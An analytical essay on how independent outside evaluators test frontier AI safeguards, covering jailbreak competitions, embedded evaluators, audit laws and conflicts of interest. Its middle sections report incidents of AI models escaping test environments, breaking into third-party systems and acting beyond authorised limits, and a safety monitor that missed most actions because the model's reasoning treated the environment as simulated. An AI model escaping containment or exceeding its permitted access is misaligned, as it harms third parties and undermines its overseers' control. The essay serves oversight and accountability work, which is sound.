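Public competitions bring in attackers whom no developer selected. UK AISI used attacks from its Agent Security Challenge, run with the security firm Gray Swan, to compare models' robustness with their scores on a science benchmark. The benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a developer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. The organisers still choose the goals and the grader, and a company that sponsors a competition or supplies models for it may influence both.

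In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*, a summary of OpenAI's report, the companies used their existing tests with few changes and relaxed some external safeguards. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported their results alongside those of four of its own models.

These attacks and graders came from OpenAI, so they were independent of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A rival has its own interest in the outcome, but that interest is at least in finding faults. OpenAI's own models may have had an advantage, since a company often develops its models with its own tests in mind. The results for the Claude models are therefore better evidence than the comparison between the two companies. Because the safeguards were relaxed, those results apply to the models rather than the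 finished products.

### When findings return to the developer

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that UK AISI aims to inform governments about risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. To help developers, it has to share what it finds with them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than only block that attack. This makes the product safer, but the attack can no longer serve as an independent test of the safeguards.

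Defenders can also become familiar with a particular team of attackers. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. By the end, according to OpenAI, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. The safeguards had become harder for this team to beat, but another team with different habits might have found them easier. UK AISI had also spent months learning the system, an advantage a new team would lack, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

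Nor does the number of reports show how many weaknesses remain. Two teams that test the same frozen version without sharing their findings could estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count animals:

total weaknesses ≈ (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

If A finds 12 weaknesses, B finds 10 and 4 of them are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because some weaknesses are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap. CAISI and UK AISI both tested Anthropic's filters, but Anthropic describes their findings together, so readers can't calculate the overlap.

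OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, mix evidence from different sources. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the claim of greater robustness on internal and external jailbreak testing, retests of earlier jailbreaks, and new attacks by OpenAI's own automated attackers. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the set includes jailbreaks that testers found by attacking Sol, the comparison is biased against Sol, since those attacks were included because they beat it. The comparison would be fairer if an outside team spent the same number of hours attacking each model.

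### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

A developer can also overlook evidence in its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for incidents like one OpenAI had disclosed, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs and finding three incidents in which Claude reached the internet during tests involving Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

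Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic disclosed that the agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems.

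METR did not find the missing transcripts, and Anthropic's staff might eventually have noticed them. But the case suggests that having to give an outsider a full set of records can expose gaps before the outsider has read anything. An evaluator who had received only the three reported incidents could have analysed them perfectly without learning of the fourth. Access to the whole collection matters for the same reason that human graders need to read answers the automated grader passed.

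Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. If the cases were independent, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four 5% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them before the search.

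Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is another possible weakness. Anthropic separately tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the most serious of the three it studied in depth. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The larger search caught this incident, so it evidently did not fail in the same way, but a less obvious case could have misled it.

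Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its earlier claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. Anthropic corrected itself without waiting for an outside verdict, which counts in favour of internal review when staff have enough time.

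METR will investigate all four incidents. It has access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can continue only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

### What companies have promised and states require

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and their training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, several large AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement to work with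 "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had begun to receive this access. Its conditions for independence include a requirement that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, adds that six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except for user data, legal material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's analysis but can ask METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance. METR therefore has more freedom to publish than it had in its June test for OpenAI.

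OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes with long quotations from their terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run and the agreed access, it chooses its own priorities, searches and experiments.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models act covertly against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
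- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety.
- Transluce, another evaluator of AI models, is the fourth.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because they limit access to particular projects. Goodfire's role also shows the need to ask separately how findings are used. An organisation that mainly helps developers improve a model may do valuable work, but it is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

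None of these arrangements, as the companies describe them, determines who writes the attacks or what grades the answers in a test of safeguards. METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest because METR designs its own experiments, but the agreement covers misbehaviour during training, not resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to another stress test of OpenAI's monitoring.

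State law depends less on a company's goodwill. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California provides for a registry of auditors. These provisions cover how often audits happen and who is eligible to do them. Unless detailed rules also cover attacks and graders, an auditor could meet both requirements by rerunning the developer's own test.

### Security, speed and knowledge

Developers have good reasons to limit outsiders' control. A model without safeguards is dangerous to hand over, and outside tests have gone wrong. In addition to the incidents at Irregular, OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two external partners had found model activity that went beyond the intended limits of their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident at UK AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately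 given it access.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so keeping a test inside the company does not make it safe. Security concerns mainly justify controlling where the model runs, so an outside evaluator can work on the developer's secure systems and still write its own attacks and choose its own grader.

Speed is a harder problem, because developers change safeguards up to the day of release and an outside test takes time. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented UK AISI from checking the final setup. Evaluators who already work inside the company could check such changes faster. When outside evaluators can't finish checking the final version in time, the developer can at least disclose this, as OpenAI did.

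Developers also know where their systems are weak, and sharing this knowledge helps testers. Anthropic gave government testers classifier scores, lists of known vulnerabilities, specific prohibited requests and its evaluation criteria, and found that this let the testers concentrate on valuable areas instead of "searching blindly". The same documents can steer testers towards problems the company already knows about. An evaluator could avoid this by testing its own ideas first and recording the results before reading the developer's files.

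Evaluators argue that they need freedom from commercial pressure as well as access. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The usual defence of such ties is that someone has to pay for evaluations and few organisations have the necessary skills. If a public body distributed a levy on developers, they would still pay for evaluations but would no longer choose their evaluators. No current arrangement described here works this way.

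Gyges objects that METR lacks independence even without such contracts. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Publishing the grading rules and letting a second group regrade the saved answers would make personal ties matter less, but METR would still have no power to continue if Anthropic ended its access.

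Formal access may also be worth less if employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Under the November agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions.
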